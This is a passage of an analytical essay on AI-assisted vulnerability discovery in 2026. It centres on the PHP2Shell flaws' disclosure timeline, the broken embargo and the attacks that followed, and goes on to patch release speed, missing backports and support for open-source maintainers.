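A developer had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team worked out several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or creating a new problem. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and the team made decisions by consensus, so the work repeatedly stalled. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". AI-assisted researchers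 then showed how dangerous the flaw was:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif began an audit of PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying flaw to PHP |
| 19–24 August | Wiz found the problem with the help of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed that it could take over websites, and reported it |
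| 18 September | OpenAI reported further ways to attack PHP |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announced the coming fix and moved its release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The planned time for the emergency release, which PHP published that day |

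(Times are UTC. The dates come from the PHP Foundation and from Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduces.)

According to Wiz's timeline, PHP acknowledged Wiz's reports and started a coordinated fix on 21 September, but the PHP Foundation says the repair was its top priority from 11 August. Both could be right if the PHP team was already working on Calif's report before it replied to Wiz.

The fix took 71 days from the first August report, which is within the traditional 90-day deadline but longer than Project Zero and Anthropic will normally allow under their new policies. If Project Zero had found this flaw under the 60-day limit it will adopt in February, the details would have become public 11 days before the fix. The new deadlines may push projects to decide faster, as PHP needed to, but a fix to the core of a programming language also takes time to test.

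The embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret until the planned release, was broken two days early. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the foundation blames Chainguard, a software security company. The CVE numbers carried no technical details, but Calif's video revealed a few. In a passage Willison quotes, the PHP Foundation says the video sped up other people's work on exploits.

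### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

Attacks began before the fix was released, but sources disagree about how long before. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) puts the first attempt seen by a security company on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the release. The company's data come from decoy servers that record attacks but can't be taken over, so they show attempts and not successes. By the morning of 21 October, still before the release, web hosting companies had reported several incidents of active exploitation, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

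If the earlier date is right, somebody was trying to use the flaws three days before the CVE numbers spread. They could have heard about the flaws privately or found them independently. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with that claim, since the August reports came before any recorded attack. Even so, defenders did not finish the fix before the attacks began.

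Attempts to exploit the flaws increased sharply once the patches were out. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had succeeded, but that the mass attacks many people had feared had not occurred. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network linked to the US government. A month after the release, another flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

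By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins isn't enough to tell, because the alarm may have prevented attacks. Companies such as Cloudflare had prepared protections before the release, and many server owners updated in a hurry. Some victims may also not have noticed a break-in yet.

### Updates that install themselves

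A WordPress flaw three months earlier shows how much the method of updating matters. Searchlight Cyber found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, and published it on 17 July. Attackers could use it to take over an ordinary WordPress site without logging in. Searchlight Cyber, which sells early warnings of such flaws, says they began doing so less than two days after the patch.

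WordPress's security team forced websites to install the update automatically. Wordfence therefore expects that most sites were soon safe, though it saw a high volume of attacks (*WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data*, 2026). The flaw also affected only versions released since December 2025. PHP's flaws went back more than a decade, and its developers cannot force an update onto other people's servers, many of which still use outdated versions of PHP.

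Browsers also update automatically, and their makers are now trying to release updates more often. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Chrome is moving to a major release every two weeks with weekly security updates, and Google is testing two security releases a week. If fixes are ready at random times, they wait an average of three and a half days for a weekly release and less than two days for a twice-weekly one. Neither schedule is fast enough to beat an exploit that takes an hour to develop, but each day cut from the wait leaves attackers less time to prepare an attack and fewer people to target.

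Chrome's process of triaging, fixing, testing and releasing now takes one or two days. Waiting for users to restart the browser can add considerably to the risk. On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, which would make most restarts unnecessary.

### Fixes that never reach a release

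Some fixes never reach users. Developers usually work on a main copy of the code and maintain released versions separately, so they have to copy each security fix into every version they still support. If the volunteer behind the recipe program fixes the main copy but forgets the released version, people will keep downloading the flawed program while attackers can learn about the flaw from the public fix.

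Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca searched open-source projects for security fixes that had not been copied to older versions. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says the results are "in the thousands", including serious flaws in popular projects. The maintainers generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability, but copying fixes is mostly manual work and small teams tend to concentrate on new features. Some had set up automatic copying but didn't use it, or it didn't work properly.

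His total is a rough count given in conversation, and he doesn't say how many of the results maintainers have confirmed. If even a small share are real, though, faster release schedules won't help the people affected, because the fixes they need aren't among those waiting to be released. In that case, counts of "patched" flaws, such as Anthropic's, can also include some that are still present in the version people use.

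### Help for maintainers

Companies, foundations and governments have responded with money, staff and shared organisations. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on PHP with its maintainers and with Calif, Wiz, Cloudflare and others. The maintainers led the repair, and the outside companies contributed research, technical support and protections for servers that had not yet been updated. The PHP Foundation (2026) had also received a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund to which Google and other donors had given $12.5 million. The Foundation says several people could not have worked on the flaws full time without its funding.

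Even with this help, people who know the code are still needed. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a team member describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between July and the October release, they published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

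At least five industry projects announced within about two months in 2026 aim to share such work. The Linux Foundation's Akrites collects vulnerability reports centrally and has its own response team. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell to protect the open-source software their business customers use, Chainguard launched Athena, and a financial industry group formed the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance. Under its Gold Eagle programme, the US government plans a similar clearing house that would also cover critical infrastructure.

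A shared body could merge forty reports of the same flaw into one, which would address Torvalds's complaint. It could also send engineers to projects with only one volunteer. Poireault quotes Chainguard's security chief as saying that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". It is too early to know whether such shared bodies shorten the time to a fix. They would also be attractive targets for spies and criminals, because they would hold details of many unrepaired flaws.

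### Can anyone still keep a flaw secret?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that embargoes no longer work as they used to. Developers of OCaml software shared a security patch for discussion, expecting to have a week or two to release it. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving requests that looked like attempts to use the flaw. Madhavapeddy concludes that automated systems are watching public code. He also showed with his own agents that a slight hint can be enough to find a flaw. He recommends faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's summary in *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

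The ten minutes are a single observation, and websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. His experiments with agents are better evidence. The PHP case also gives him some support. According to Recorded Future, the security company watchTowr reported reproducing one of the flaws before technical details leaked.

But the PHP embargo lasted ten weeks, even though three separate groups had found the flaw within two weeks of one another. Publishing the flaw in August would have exposed most of the web to attack before anyone could fix it. Secrecy still seems useful while developers prepare a patch, but it is much less useful once they have discussed the patch in public or announced that a serious flaw exists.

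This makes large repairs harder, because hosting companies and firewall providers need to know about a flaw early to protect their customers, but each additional person who knows can leak it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has used the PHP case to draw up a five-stage plan for future disclosures, in which the maintainers decide who learns first. The plan makes the maintainers clearly responsible for that decision, but it doesn't prevent a mistake like the video from Calif, a company that had known about the flaw from the start.

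### Do defenders gain in the long run?

Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, because developers will catch flaws before release, but it considers the period before then risky. Google is more confident and writes that its measures keep the advantage with defenders. Developers can search their code before attackers see it, and they can repair a flaw without building an exploit. They can also use AI to rewrite code so that whole types of mistake become impossible or harmless. Google is moving parts of Chrome to Rust, a memory-safe programming language, and 97% of the Chrome code it writes itself now passes strict checks for unsafe memory access. But such changes would leave many logic bugs, and by Stenberg's count a memory-safe language would have prevented few of curl's recent vulnerabilities.

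The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on the difference between writing a patch and installing it. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and draft patches, but a hospital may still have to wait until it can switch off a scanner to install one. Xiao and colleagues list medical devices, industrial control systems and internet-connected household devices among the hardest to update. Some can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods, and others only when the manufacturer supplies a new version.

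For such systems, a surge of fixes can be harmful. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, but each fix also gave attackers a clue for attacking anyone still using version 148. As AI finds more flaws and developers fix them, the gap in security widens between users who update within days and those who take months.

Defenders are therefore likely to gain first where one organisation controls both the software and its updates, as with Chrome, or can force an update, as WordPress did. Where updates depend on thousands of separate owners, attackers are likely to gain, at least for some years. The long-run prediction also assumes that developers will remove flaws faster than better models uncover new ones, and there is little sign of that yet in the curl project. For systems that can't be updated quickly, Anthropic recommends older precautions such as hardened network settings,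 multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, because they don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time.
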